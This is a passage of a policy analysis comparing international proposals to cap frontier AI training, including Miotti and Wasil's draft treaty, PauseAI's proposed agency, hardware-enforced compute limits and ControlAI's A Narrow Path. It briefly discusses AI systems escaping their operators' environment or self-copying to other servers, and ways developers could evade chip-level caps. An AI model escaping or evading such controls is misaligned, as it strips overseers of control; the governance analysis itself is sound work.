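Other proposals make different exceptions. Scholefield and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others that defines its limits by risk instead of FLOP. A joint laboratory could develop models beyond a "tolerable" level of risk, but nobody could go beyond an "unacceptable" one until adequate means of control existed. These limits need no adjustment as algorithms improve, but someone has to measure the risk before training starts. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website exempts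 activities instead of an institution. Its Executive Council could authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as safety evaluations, medical technology or self-driving vehicles, if the Director-General judged them safe. No organisation would hold a standing right to exceed the limit, though the forum reader's objection to exceptions applies here as well. Bilge and Miotti kept the joint laboratory in *A Narrow Path*, the 2024 plan they wrote with two others.

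### Who controls the only laboratory

A laboratory would hold great power even if it never lost control of a system. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that safe general-purpose systems could eventually do a large share of the economic work people now do. If only one organisation may build such systems, whoever directs it decides which countries get them and on what terms, and a state that captured it would have no competitor.

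Miotti and Wasil reply in *Taking control* that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of a technology that a few companies now develop. Hausenloy and colleagues add that developing countries have little influence over those companies and would gain some through membership. This is a fair point compared with the present, but the proposed secrecy makes oversight difficult. Citizens and most member governments would have to trust reports from a closed site whose scientists risk prison for talking, and the proposal does not specify how members would vote or who could order the laboratory to stop. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that broad participation conflicts with security. They also offer the alternative of a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, and concede that it would be harder to secure and control. It would also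 be harder for one state to seize.

*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from proposals for central control of AI development. It would give every participating nation, as well as the central organisation, significant means to monitor and halt dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. A government that distrusted the central organisation would then not have to rely on its goodwill, but any participating government could also use these means against a laboratory that was following the rules.

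## Miotti and Wasil's Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence

Miotti and Wasil's draft of November 2023 has fourteen short articles. It doesn't set up a laboratory or, initially, an international agency, so national governments would have to stop dangerous training themselves. The title and several clauses follow the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which outlaws nuclear arms for its member states. In the preamble, the parties affirm that AI poses risks at least as severe as those from nuclear war and uncontrolled pandemics.

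### What Article II forbids

Under Article II, each state party would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The ban would cover armed forces as well as civilians, unlike the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues. Anyone who develops or uses a system between the Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold would have to show that they follow appropriate regulations and safeguards, such as information security rules, risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. The ban on training starts at a thousand times the 10^21 FLOP that Scholefield and colleagues list for the draft.

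The oversight threshold of 10^21 FLOP covers even small systems. A single H100 at half speed would reach it in 23 days, and OpenAI used nearly twice as much compute for GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone can download GPT-2, and Article II covers use as well as development, so a hobbyist who ran it would have to show compliance. The treaty also requires states to report large concentrations of "advanced hardware", which it defines as chips that can build a system above the Danger Threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has about a twelfth of the H100's speed and could build such a system in about nine months. Miotti and Wasil argued in *Taking control*, their policy paper of the same autumn, that monitoring could spare ordinary consumers because AI chips differ so much from consumer ones. That holds for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which the same card would take more than 700 years to reach,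 but not for 10^21.

A separate paragraph of Article II prohibits human-level AI, superintelligence and other highly dangerous systems, however little compute they need. Article I defines human-level AI as AI that performs as well as people "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil cite GPT-4's scores as evidence that existing systems already match or surpass people on a variety of such tasks. GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, the 88th on the law school admission test and the 99th on the verbal part of the SAT. On that evidence, a strict reader could conclude that GPT-4 already met the definition. The draft includes no test for whether a system meets it and no body to apply one, so each government would decide for its own companies.

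Article I also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers mostly train large models in formats of 16 bits or fewer. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, uses 16-bit speeds to match how OpenAI trained GPT-4. Read literally, the definition would exclude most of the operations in a modern training run, though a one-line correction would fix this. If regulators instead counted two 16-bit operations as one 32-bit operation, the limit would double, but GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 would still exceed it.

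### Models that already existed

Unlike a cap on training alone, the ban on possession and use would outlaw models that were already on the market. GPT-4's training compute was 21 times the limit. Epoch AI lists a second model from that month, Inflection-2, at 10^25 FLOP, a figure published by its developer, the start-up Inflection.

The public could already download some of these models, so no government could recall them. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) counted 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 38 were downloadable, including about five above 10^24. The largest downloadable model was Falcon-180B, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which an institute in Abu Dhabi had released two months before the draft. Anyone in a member state who had saved a copy would be breaking the law. The problem has since grown. Scher and colleagues put the number of models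 above 10^24 at 50 to 100 by mid-2025.

The draft has no transition for existing models that it would ban. The nuclear ban treaty does have one, according to the Centre for International Law's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). A state that joins with nuclear weapons must declare them within 30 days and take them out of operation immediately. Within 60 days it must submit a plan for destroying them under verification, by a deadline that the parties set. Miotti and Wasil adopted the treaty's list of banned activities but left out these steps. A government could prepare before ratifying, but after that it would have only 60 days, or 30 if it joined later, before GPT-4 became illegal on its territory. Deleting a model would also be harder to verify than dismantling a warhead, because models are easy to copy.

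The reasoning in *Taking control* does not obviously support such a broad ban. Miotti and Wasil describe the leading systems of 2023 as "not yet powerful enough to pose extinction risks". If they were right, a treaty to prevent extinction did not need to take GPT-4 off the market. In Article III, the parties recognise that better techniques, including new ways of prompting a model, will lower the compute that dangerous AI requires. This partly justifies the ban, because a harmless model might later become dangerous. A total ban would also treat all states alike, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let five keep their weapons. But American companies would lose the most from it, and a cap would achieve little without the United States.

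Companies might find a loophole in the treaty's wording. The thresholds depend on the compute "required to develop" a system, and that amount falls as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen to 10^24 FLOP by about the middle of 2026, and the model would have become legal. "Required to develop" probably refers to the compute a developer actually used, since otherwise the ban would lapse for one model after another.

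### Reviews, drills and reports

The parties would hold a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues note that Heim and Koessler would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. The draft's bigger problem is that it has no voting rule or amendment procedure. A future agency could adjust both thresholds, but until it existed the conference could only discuss changes. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a party with large data centres could keep the old limit while others lowered theirs.

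Article IV requires each party to prepare emergency plans and test them regularly. A government must be able to stop a training run before or immediately after it crosses 10^24 FLOP, and to cut off access to a dangerous model that a company offers online. Miotti and Wasil describe such a drill in *Taking control*. Officials would contact OpenAI and have it withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes, as if a new prompting technique had let users carry out very dangerous cyberattacks. The treaty itself would require OpenAI to permanently withdraw the version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4.

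The drill would work for a model that stays on its owner's servers, but not for Falcon-180B. Stopping a training run in time has also become harder. Lee estimates that at the end of 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized runs each month. At that rate, a run using the whole site would reach 10^24 FLOP in under two hours. Officials who waited for signs of trouble would almost certainly be too late, so a plan would have to rely on advance notice of large runs. Miotti and Wasil propose a government register of all development above a FLOP threshold in their policy paper, but they left it out of the treaty.

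Article V would require states to report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware to the "relevant international authorities". The draft does not define a large concentration, as a reader on an online forum pointed out. A few dozen H100s could reach the prohibition threshold within a year, so a state that reported only its big data centres could leave out many sites capable of reaching it. The parties also recognise that inspectors would need to be able to check declared sites and find secret ones, but they promise only to negotiate a protocol that would give independent evaluators access.

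Under the treaty, states that suspect anyone of building a highly dangerous system would report their suspicion to the United Nations Security Council. Rahman and colleagues counted 81 models, of which developers in the United States had made 43 and developers in China 19. Both countries can veto Council action, so enforcement would be weakest against the two states where a violation is most likely.

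Article VIII adds a hotline between national leaders, a similar channel for civilian developers, and protection for whistleblowers. Developers would have to share evidence of dangerous work, including other companies' suspected violations. Whistleblowers would be protected if they report to the state where the work takes place or to a trusted international agency, which has not yet been created. An engineer who discovered a secret military project would therefore have no protection for reporting it to anyone except that agency or the government running the project.

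### What binds a state before the agency exists

Article VI commits the parties only to negotiate in good faith towards an agency that would verify compliance. Their other duties would apply from the day the treaty entered into force. Each state would have to pass laws against training above the limit, prepare emergency plans and report suspected violations. A company in a member state that exceeded the limit would face its own country's courts, and a government that let it continue would breach international law. But no outsider would have the right to check compliance, and the draft includes no penalty. The parties would settle disputes by consultation, negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

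The NPT avoided much of this gap by relying on an agency that already existed. Article III of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), gives states without nuclear weapons 180 days to start negotiating inspection agreements with the IAEA. The agreements must enter into force within 18 months of the start of talks. Miotti and Wasil set no dates, and their promise resembles the NPT's pledge to negotiate an end to the nuclear arms race "at an early date". The five recognised nuclear-weapon states still have their arsenals more than half a century after that pledge.

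Miotti and Wasil fix the strictest rule immediately and leave its inspectors for later. One could defend this order by arguing that danger is close and building an agency takes years. States could meanwhile watch one another's largest data centres by satellite, as they watch missile sites, though this would not reveal a few dozen chips in an ordinary building. Scholefield and colleagues report contrary advice from the legal researchers José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who favour a framework convention, a treaty that begins with general obligations and adds detail through later protocols, but would specify the means of verification and create the institution at the start.

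Article VI also conflicts with Article II. The agency would study very powerful AI systems to learn how to control them, but Article II bans possession of such systems with no exception for the agency. If the agency obtained compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence, it could lift the 10^24 limit. The separate ban on these systems would remain, because the treaty has no similar provision for lifting it.

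### Joining with two states and leaving in six months

The treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it. If those states were Malta and Fiji, no training run would stop, because neither has a company that trains models anywhere near 10^24 FLOP. Their citizens would lose access to GPT-4 and every other model above the limit, while the rest of the world went on using them. The draft also contains no trade measures that the two states could use to press others to join.

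The low number makes sense if the two states are the United States and China, because they could then begin without waiting for dozens of other countries to ratify. The treaty could have ensured this by naming both as required ratifiers, as the NPT did with three nuclear powers. A treaty can have many ratifications without the states that matter most. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban treaty, although UNODA records that 122 states voted for it in 2017 and that it entered into force in January 2021, after the fiftieth ratification.

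| | Miotti and Wasil's draft (2023) | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear ban treaty (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | 60 days after 2 ratifications | ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | 90 days after 50 ratifications |
| Notice of withdrawal | 6 months | 3 months | 12 months, or until the end of any war the state is fighting |
| Who receives the notice | UN Secretary-General | all parties and the Security Council | UN Secretary-General |
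| Changes to the treaty | yearly review, no voting rule | majority that includes all nuclear-weapon states | two-thirds vote, then ratification |

The withdrawal clause adapts the NPT's, which Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace to the 1963 treaty against most nuclear tests, to which the NPT's drafters added further conditions. Miotti and Wasil kept the requirement that a withdrawing state decide that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests and state what those events are. They dropped the duty to inform the Security Council and doubled the notice period to six months. That is half the notice required by the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and they left out that treaty's rule that a state at war cannot leave until the war ends.

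In all three treaties, the withdrawing state judges its own reasons. North Korea showed how loosely a government can interpret a withdrawal clause. When it announced its withdrawal in January 2003, it claimed that it had already served nearly all of its notice period during an earlier attempt to withdraw in 1993. The IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council the following month, but according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), the parties had still issued no statement on the withdrawal itself.

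A party leaving the treaty could not lawfully train above the limit during its six-month notice period, but it could lawfully buy chips and build data centres, which the draft does not limit. Once the notice expired, a site the size of Colossus 2 could exceed the limit within minutes. The notice period would therefore give other governments time to negotiate or impose sanctions, but would barely delay a state that had prepared.

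### How the treaty fits the policy paper

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil propose a cap of 10^24 FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT", and a multinational laboratory, MAGIC, which the treaty text leaves out. Under their plan, one major country, probably the United States or Britain, would first impose a national cap and build the means to halt a training run. It would then draft a treaty and present it at a summit six months after Britain's, and most of the major AI powers would sign within a year. Countries that did not join would face export controls on chips and possibly sanctions, while members would receive technical help. The draft treaty includes none of these incentives, and no country took the first step.

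The paper also proposes a stricter rule for models between the two thresholds, requiring developers to prove that extinction risk is acceptably low. Miotti and Wasil concede that experts do not know how to prove this. They suggest borrowing from nuclear regulation, which requires operators to show that a reactor adds less than a fixed amount to its neighbours' cancer risk. AI developers have nothing comparable to the decades of reactor data that nuclear engineers use for this calculation. The paper does not specify the lower threshold, but at the treaty's figure of 10^21 FLOP, its rule would in practice ban the training of anything much larger than GPT-2.

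Miotti and Wasil prefer this burden of proof to the voluntary policies that companies such as Anthropic had begun to adopt. Those policies let a company keep scaling until tests find a dangerous capability. Miotti and Wasil object that nobody has a complete list of such capabilities or reliable tests for them. They also note that a company may abandon its policy if it decides that a competitor is acting recklessly. A treaty would remove that excuse when both companies are in member states, but a government could make the same claim about a rival and withdraw with six months' notice.

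Miotti and Wasil support a limit of 10^24 by citing hardware progress, GPT-4's exam results and forecasts by leading developers that human-level AI could arrive within a few years. These are reasons for a low limit, but they do not show why it should be 10^24 rather than 10^23 or 10^25. A limit set too high could let someone build human-level AI outside the laboratory, and one set too low would delay harmless work. The paper mixes up these two errors, which may confuse readers.

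A version of the paper dated 30 September 2025 lists Miotti as its only author and credits the treaty to him alone. It still describes the 2023 summit as upcoming and keeps the limit at 10^24 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil had wanted the limit revised as algorithms improved. If algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year, the limit would have had to fall to about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP by September 2025 to stay as strict as it was in autumn 2023.

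## PauseAI's proposed treaty and its thresholds

PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a treaty that sets up an inspection agency from the start and gives it power over both training and release. Miotti and Wasil would have banned large training runs first and negotiated the agency later. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023, starting with a Discord server. According to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 post by its leaders da Rui and Fournes, the group now has an organised presence in more than 15 countries and has spent less than $600,000 in three years. Its protests are still small. PauseAI reported around 500 people at its largest London march, while da Rui and Fournes count 300.

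Chief executive Fournes and da Rui leave policy drafting mainly to organisations such as MIRI. They think a movement needs one clear demand, and they would stop calling for a pause if a better way of preventing catastrophe emerged. PauseAI's proposal is therefore a short web page. The versions of October 2024 and February 2025 list what the treaty should achieve, but not how it would enter into force, how a state could leave, or what would happen to a state that broke it.

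### What the agency would decide

In October 2024, PauseAI called for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). The treaty would create an international AI safety agency similar to the IAEA. Developers would need the agency's approval to train any model above a certain size (PauseAI's example is one billion parameters). They would also need approval to deploy a model, after independent testers had checked it for dangerous capabilities. Above a much higher threshold, developers could train general systems only if they could guarantee that the systems would be safe.

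PauseAI's proposed agency would have more power than the IAEA, on which it is modeled. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, but national regulators decide whether a reactor may operate. PauseAI would give an international body the equivalent decision for AI models. An agency that tested every model before release would constantly risk the leaks that Trager and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Nobody could meet the safety condition today, so, like MAGIC's demand for proof, it would work as a ban. PauseAI accepts this, writing that the alignment problem may be unsolvable and that in that case governments should never allow such training. In its milder March charter, PauseAI (2026) calls for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place and says it is not asking for AI development to stop permanently. If governments agreed on standards without solving alignment, the pause would end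 under the charter but continue under the proposal.

PauseAI does not ask for an exempt laboratory like MAGIC, arguing that putting all development in one organisation would create a single point of failure. It would leave the question of a joint project until countries had paused and stopped racing.

### Testing the thresholds

In the 2024 version, the strict rule covers any model that has more than 10^12 parameters, uses more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The compute limit is ten times Miotti and Wasil's. It also conflicts with the headline demand, which targets only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice the permitted compute, so a developer who trained an exact copy of it would break the rule.

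The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token makes it possible to compare the parameter thresholds with the compute limit, if one adds the common assumption of about 20 training tokens for each parameter. A model with N parameters then takes

6 × N × 20N = 120 N² FLOP

| PauseAI's threshold | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 H100s at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, by size | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 4 minutes |
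| Ban, by compute | about 290 billion | 10^25 | 7.7 months |
| Ban, by size | 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 7.7 years |

The approval requirement would start at about 1/80,000 of the compute limit. An agency may want to review many models it would never forbid, but setting the threshold this low undermines PauseAI's own case for enforcement. PauseAI argues that governments can police training by tracking chips because a model the size of GPT-3 costs millions of dollars to train. Training a typical one-billion-parameter model takes about 1/2,600 of the compute used for GPT-3, and a single H100 would finish it in under three days. Inspectors could not find such runs by watching data centres. The requirement would also cover narrow systems, such as a large image classifier, because PauseAI exempts narrow AI only from the ban.

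Parameter counts are a poor guide to compute. A developer that stayed just under one billion parameters could train for as long as it liked without approval. Training such a model on the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3 would take about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 700 times the figure in the table.

The trillion-parameter limit would rarely matter for a model that uses all its parameters on every token, because the compute limit would cap it at about 290 billion parameters. It matters more for designs like DeepSeek-V3, which uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time. A version of that model 50% larger, trained on the same data, would have more than a trillion parameters but take only about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, half the compute limit.

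In February, PauseAI (2025) replaced its comparison to GPT-4 with an expected score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent. The new threshold is numerical, but someone still has to predict the score before training starts, and PauseAI does not specify who. A company could also try to stay below the threshold by leaving exam subjects out of the training data while still teaching the model to write code.

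The exam condition has an advantage over the compute limit because it does not loosen as algorithms improve. If algorithms became 2.5 times more efficient each year, a developer could have matched GPT-4 by March 2026 with roughly an eighth of the compute PauseAI would allow. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5 per cent on the exam after a training run that used about a third of the compute limit, so it would have met only the exam condition of the three.

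PauseAI chose these conditions to avoid defining "narrow" AI because, it says, companies would have strong incentives to stretch any such definition. The 2025 version instead defines a general model as one that meets at least one condition. A protein-folding model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would therefore count as general, even though PauseAI says it does not want to restrict narrow systems.

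PauseAI acknowledges in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that a compute limit will not be enough, because better data, better algorithms and different ways of running a model can greatly improve performance. It therefore suggests limiting the publication of more efficient methods and, if superintelligence might become possible on consumer hardware, slowing advances in chip design and manufacturing. Slowing chip progress would affect nearly everyone who uses a computer, while a compute cap would affect a few companies. Daniel Tan objects that PauseAI's approach assumes developers make progress by training bigger models, while gains increasingly come from using more compute at inference. Approval before deployment would give the agency some control over inference, but PauseAI sets no limit on how much compute a developer may use to run an approved model.

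### A treaty that no single country can block

The October 2024 version required all UN member states to sign. Read literally, this would have let any one of 193 countries block the treaty by refusing to sign. By February 2025 PauseAI had concluded that three AI safety summits had produced nothing legally binding and that ordinary treaty-making was slow and prone to vetoes. It asked for a faster process that involved the United States and China and that no single country could veto, though it still wanted "buy-in from all countries".

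A majority can adopt a treaty text over one government's objection, but it cannot make that government join. For example, no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban treaty. If the United States and China are both essential to a compute treaty, either can defeat it by staying out.

Da Rui and Fournes rely on political pressure to close this gap. They want enough support in several major powers to make staying out of the treaty unattractive, and they expect a sudden event to create an opening for talks. A government with enough standing would then have to convene them, as Britain convened the 2023 summit. In February 2026 PauseAI called a demonstration outside the European Parliament to ask the EU to start negotiations. Da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of that parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

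PauseAI's *Theory of Change* cites the treaties against blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as precedents. The CFC treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join. The 2024 and 2025 versions of PauseAI's proposal include no comparable penalty. Both urged individual countries, above all the United States, to pause immediately without waiting for the others. Da Rui and Fournes now say the demand is "never a unilateral pause", partly to answer the objection that the West would stop and China would win.

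In April, PauseAI (2026) named the proposed body the AI Safety Agency (AISA) and also proposed letting a "sufficiently large coalition" of opposing signatories veto the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one. They could object to the instructions its operators gave it or the values its developers had instilled. The veto addresses the question of who decides what a safe and very powerful system is for, which MAGIC's designers left open.

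The veto's effect depends largely on how many states must support it. If a third of the UN's members were enough, 65 states could block a deployment that most of the world wanted. If it took a majority, 97 states would have to agree, and a powerful country might persuade enough of them to abstain. The veto might also come too late. Because it applies to deployment, a company or government may already have the system when states vote, and may be strong enough to ignore the result.

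### Building the limit into chips

PauseAI lists many ways to verify a pause, from monitoring energy use to inspecting chip factories, but explains little about how they would fit together. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), including Meindertsma, tried to combine such measures into a system that would make forbidden training runs technically infeasible as well as illegal. They describe eleven mechanisms, most of them from a 2024 report by MIRI researchers, and group them into those that act on the chips themselves, those that trace chips and customers, and those that work through law.

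They do not propose a compute limit of their own, and mention 10^25 FLOP only as an example from existing proposals. An expert panel would lower the limit whenever a new model reached a given level of performance with less compute than its predecessors. They would not use capability tests as the main trigger, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Meindertsma's own organisation, PauseAI, uses a test score as a trigger alongside model size and compute.

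The technical mechanisms differ widely in how close they are to use. The table gives the paper's ratings.

| Mechanism | How it works | Research still needed | Resistance to tampering | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure module | a second processor, sealed in with the chip, watches what it computes | several years | high | does not exist yet |
| FLOP cap | the chip stops at a set total | several years | high | developers may split a run into parts |
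| Offline licensing | the chip stops until an authority renews its compute budget | within a year | low if done in firmware | forged licences |
| Fixed sets | only a limited number of chips can exchange data quickly | under a year | medium | training spread over several clusters |
| Model locking | the chip encrypts the model until an authority releases a key | 1 to 5 years | high with secure hardware | the developer can still misuse the model internally |

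The mechanisms that could arrive soonest are the easiest to defeat. Manufacturers could add offline licensing to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. But each licence limits only one chip, so to enforce a treaty limit on a whole training run, the authority would have to know what all the chips were doing together. An H100 running at half speed for 30 days performs about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP. If each chip had a licence for that amount, a company with 7,800 of them could reach 10^25 FLOP in a month without any chip exceeding its limit.

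The secure module could supply that information. Each module would attach a receipt to its partial results, recording how much compute had gone into them, and pass both to the next processor. Adding up the receipts back to the model's random starting parameters would give the total compute for the run. Fixed sets look less promising. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research in which developers trained models of comparable quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, and they recommend fixed sets only in combination with other mechanisms.

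Timing is a problem for the whole plan. The paper cites a forecast that leading laboratories could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. If the secure module needs several years of research and then manufacturing, it could easily arrive after that. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want work on licensing and fixed sets to proceed in parallel.

The paper gives no maturity ratings for tracing or legal controls, but existing practice gives some indication of how mature they are. Governments already restrict exports of advanced chips, and the US Department of Commerce has proposed rules that would make cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers. A registry of every chip from the factory onwards would be harder to run, since manufacturers make millions a year and owners can move them easily. Worldwide production quotas are the furthest from current practice.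 The paper's precedents are US quotas for controlled drugs and OPEC's agreements on oil output, which cover markets very different from chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues look to the Wassenaar Arrangement for export controls, through which 42 states coordinate controls on weapons and goods with military uses. The arrangement is voluntary, China does not take part, and its members decide by consensus. A compute regime that made decisions the same way would let any member block changes, which PauseAI wants to avoid.

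### The Statement on Superintelligence

The campaign demand with the broadest support, a Future of Life Institute statement released on 22 October 2025, calls for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence but sets no compute limit. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute said they included eight Nobel laureates, as well as researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

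The introduction to the *Statement on Superintelligence* describes the text as "succinct" and gives its aim as making widely known how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Including a FLOP figure would probably have hindered that aim. Bannon and Hinton can agree that nobody should build superintelligence yet without agreeing on whether the danger begins at 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP, and most of the other signatories would have had no basis for choosing.

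Because the demand contains no number, better algorithms also cannot make it obsolete. But the organisers define superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A company can always claim that its next model will fall short of that, and a regulator could not disprove the claim before training. PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP is crude, but an inspector could apply it to a planned training run today. Another campaign group, ControlAI, had already set numerical limits in *A Narrow Path*.

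## ControlAI's phased plan, A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path*, which Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport published in 2024, is mainly about what comes after a pause, which PauseAI's request to governments leaves mostly open. It sets out what countries should do at once, what would keep their agreement from collapsing, and what research should wait until both are in place. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has based its later policy work on the plan.

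Miotti and colleagues take the risk of extinction as given. They ask what response would deal with it for at least 20 years and leave a stable world where states coordinate and no country imposes its rules on the rest. They say they found no other plan that covered the whole problem. Miotti's own 2023 treaty proposal had a cap and a promise of an agency, but almost nothing to keep states from leaving.

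### What each phase has to deliver

Phase 0, called Safety, consists of institutions, laws and policies that A Narrow Path recommends countries adopt immediately. These include a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful systems, national regulators to enforce it and an international treaty. A Narrow Path predicts that if governments carry out these measures correctly, nobody will be able to build superintelligence for 20 years.

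Phase 1, Stability, assumes those controls exist. Its international institutions have to keep them from collapsing because governments compete or because a state or private group starts its own project. Phase 2, Flourishing, begins once nobody is building superintelligence outside the rules and the international system is stable. Scientists would then work out how to measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design, with the aim of transformative AI under human control.

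The plan is riskiest in the gap between Phases 0 and 1. A country that stops its own companies puts them at a disadvantage immediately, while the institutions that would hold its rivals to the same rule come later. If Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company could catch up with a halted United States in about six months, an American government would want most of Phase 1 in place before it began Phase 0. The treaty in Phase 0 narrows this gap only if the leading states join it early.

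A limit on training FLOP may also become hard to enforce over a twenty-year moratorium. Suppose the limit starts at 10^25 FLOP and regulators lower it to offset algorithms that improve 2.5-fold a year. After ten years it would be about 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 at half speed reaches in less than four weeks. After twenty it would be about 10^17, which the same chip reaches in less than four minutes. Algorithms may well not improve that fast for that long. But if they come close, inspectors could not enforce the moratorium by finding large data centres, and it would need other rules.

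### Four prohibitions at any scale

Miotti and colleagues therefore propose four conditions for all AI systems, regardless of training compute. No AI may reach a superhuman level at general tasks, improve other AIs, be able to break out of the environment its operators have set for it, or be "unbounded". ControlAI repeats these conditions in its later briefs and applies them even to models below every compute threshold.

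The ban on superintelligence is the purpose of the plan and the hardest part to apply. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti discussed how poorly anyone can predict the capabilities of future systems. Phase 2 is supposed to produce a mature science of intelligence, so regulators in Phase 0 would have to enforce a limit on intelligence before anyone knew how to measure it. A compute threshold helps because regulators can calculate a planned model's training FLOP even if they cannot tell how capable it will be. The ban gives them grounds to act if a developer builds a dangerous system with less compute than expected.

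An unbounded system is one without a safety case, which is a robust argument that the AI will not use its dangerous capabilities. Like the rule for mid-sized models in Miotti and Wasil's policy paper, this puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it also covers small models because it has no lower limit on compute. A developer could make the argument for a small image classifier in a paragraph, but nobody can currently make it to a high standard for a large general model. A strict regulator would therefore refuse the large model, while a lenient one would accept whatever argument the industry could produce. ControlAI's brief for the United States forbids unbounded systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which would allow the systems the rule is meant to ban. The British brief states the rule correctly.

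The rule on escape covers models that copy themselves to other people's servers, but it also bars a system from gaining access to outside systems or networks, even with authorisation, if the regulator considers the extent of that access unsafe by design. An assistant that browses the web and books train tickets would therefore be legal until the regulator objected. The rule also helps enforce the compute cap, because a system running on undeclared machines would be using compute that inspectors had not counted.

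The ban on AIs improving AIs supports the cap most directly. Better algorithms loosen a fixed compute limit by a factor of g each year, and automated research could raise g. If g is 2.5, a given number of FLOP becomes 100 times as effective in about five years. If automated research raised g to 10, that would take two years.

The scope of this ban is also unclear. ControlAI aims it particularly at systems that humans have not directly written, but a developer who uses one model to write training data for another is also using an AI to improve an AI. A strict reading of the ban would forbid this practice, while the EU counts the compute spent on such data.

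One early reader wrote in October 2024 that the plan's conditions seemed fairly costly and that the measures needed to meet them were likely to be unpopular. Under the plan, regulators could stop a training run or a whole project, permanently revoke licences, have teams dismissed and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, they could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

### Licences for training runs and for computing speed

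Alongside the prohibitions, the plan would require licenses for large models, based mainly on their training compute. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a later brief for legislators in any country, divides licensing into three parts.

| Licence | Who needs it | Threshold | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | developers | more than 10^25 FLOP | submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including how to shut the system down |
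| Compute | cloud providers and data centres | more than 10^17 FLOP/s | track hardware and check who the customers are |
| Application | anyone building on a licensed model | none | show that changes to the model still meet the safety rules |

Applications that add no significant capability would get automatic approval. ControlAI's version for the United States would also require applicants to declare what they will use the model for, so that a company could not build a dangerous general system and seek approval for one narrow use.

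ControlAI's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP matches the EU's, but the EU lets a provider proceed and notify the Commission, whereas ControlAI would require developers to get permission first. Miotti and Wasil had proposed stricter compute limits in 2023, and *Taking control* made their proposed laboratory responsible for adjusting the threshold. ControlAI's threshold is ten times the one above which they would have prohibited training, and it only triggers oversight. The brief sets no compute threshold for prohibition, so the regulator could license a run of 10^27 FLOP, and any outright ban would have to come from the four prohibitions.

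A limit on speed does something that a limit on totals cannot. The total exists only when a run is over, but a data centre's speed is fixed when someone installs the chips, and an inspector can check it beforehand. Speed also determines how much warning the authorities get. If a site performs S operations a second, it needs

T = C / S

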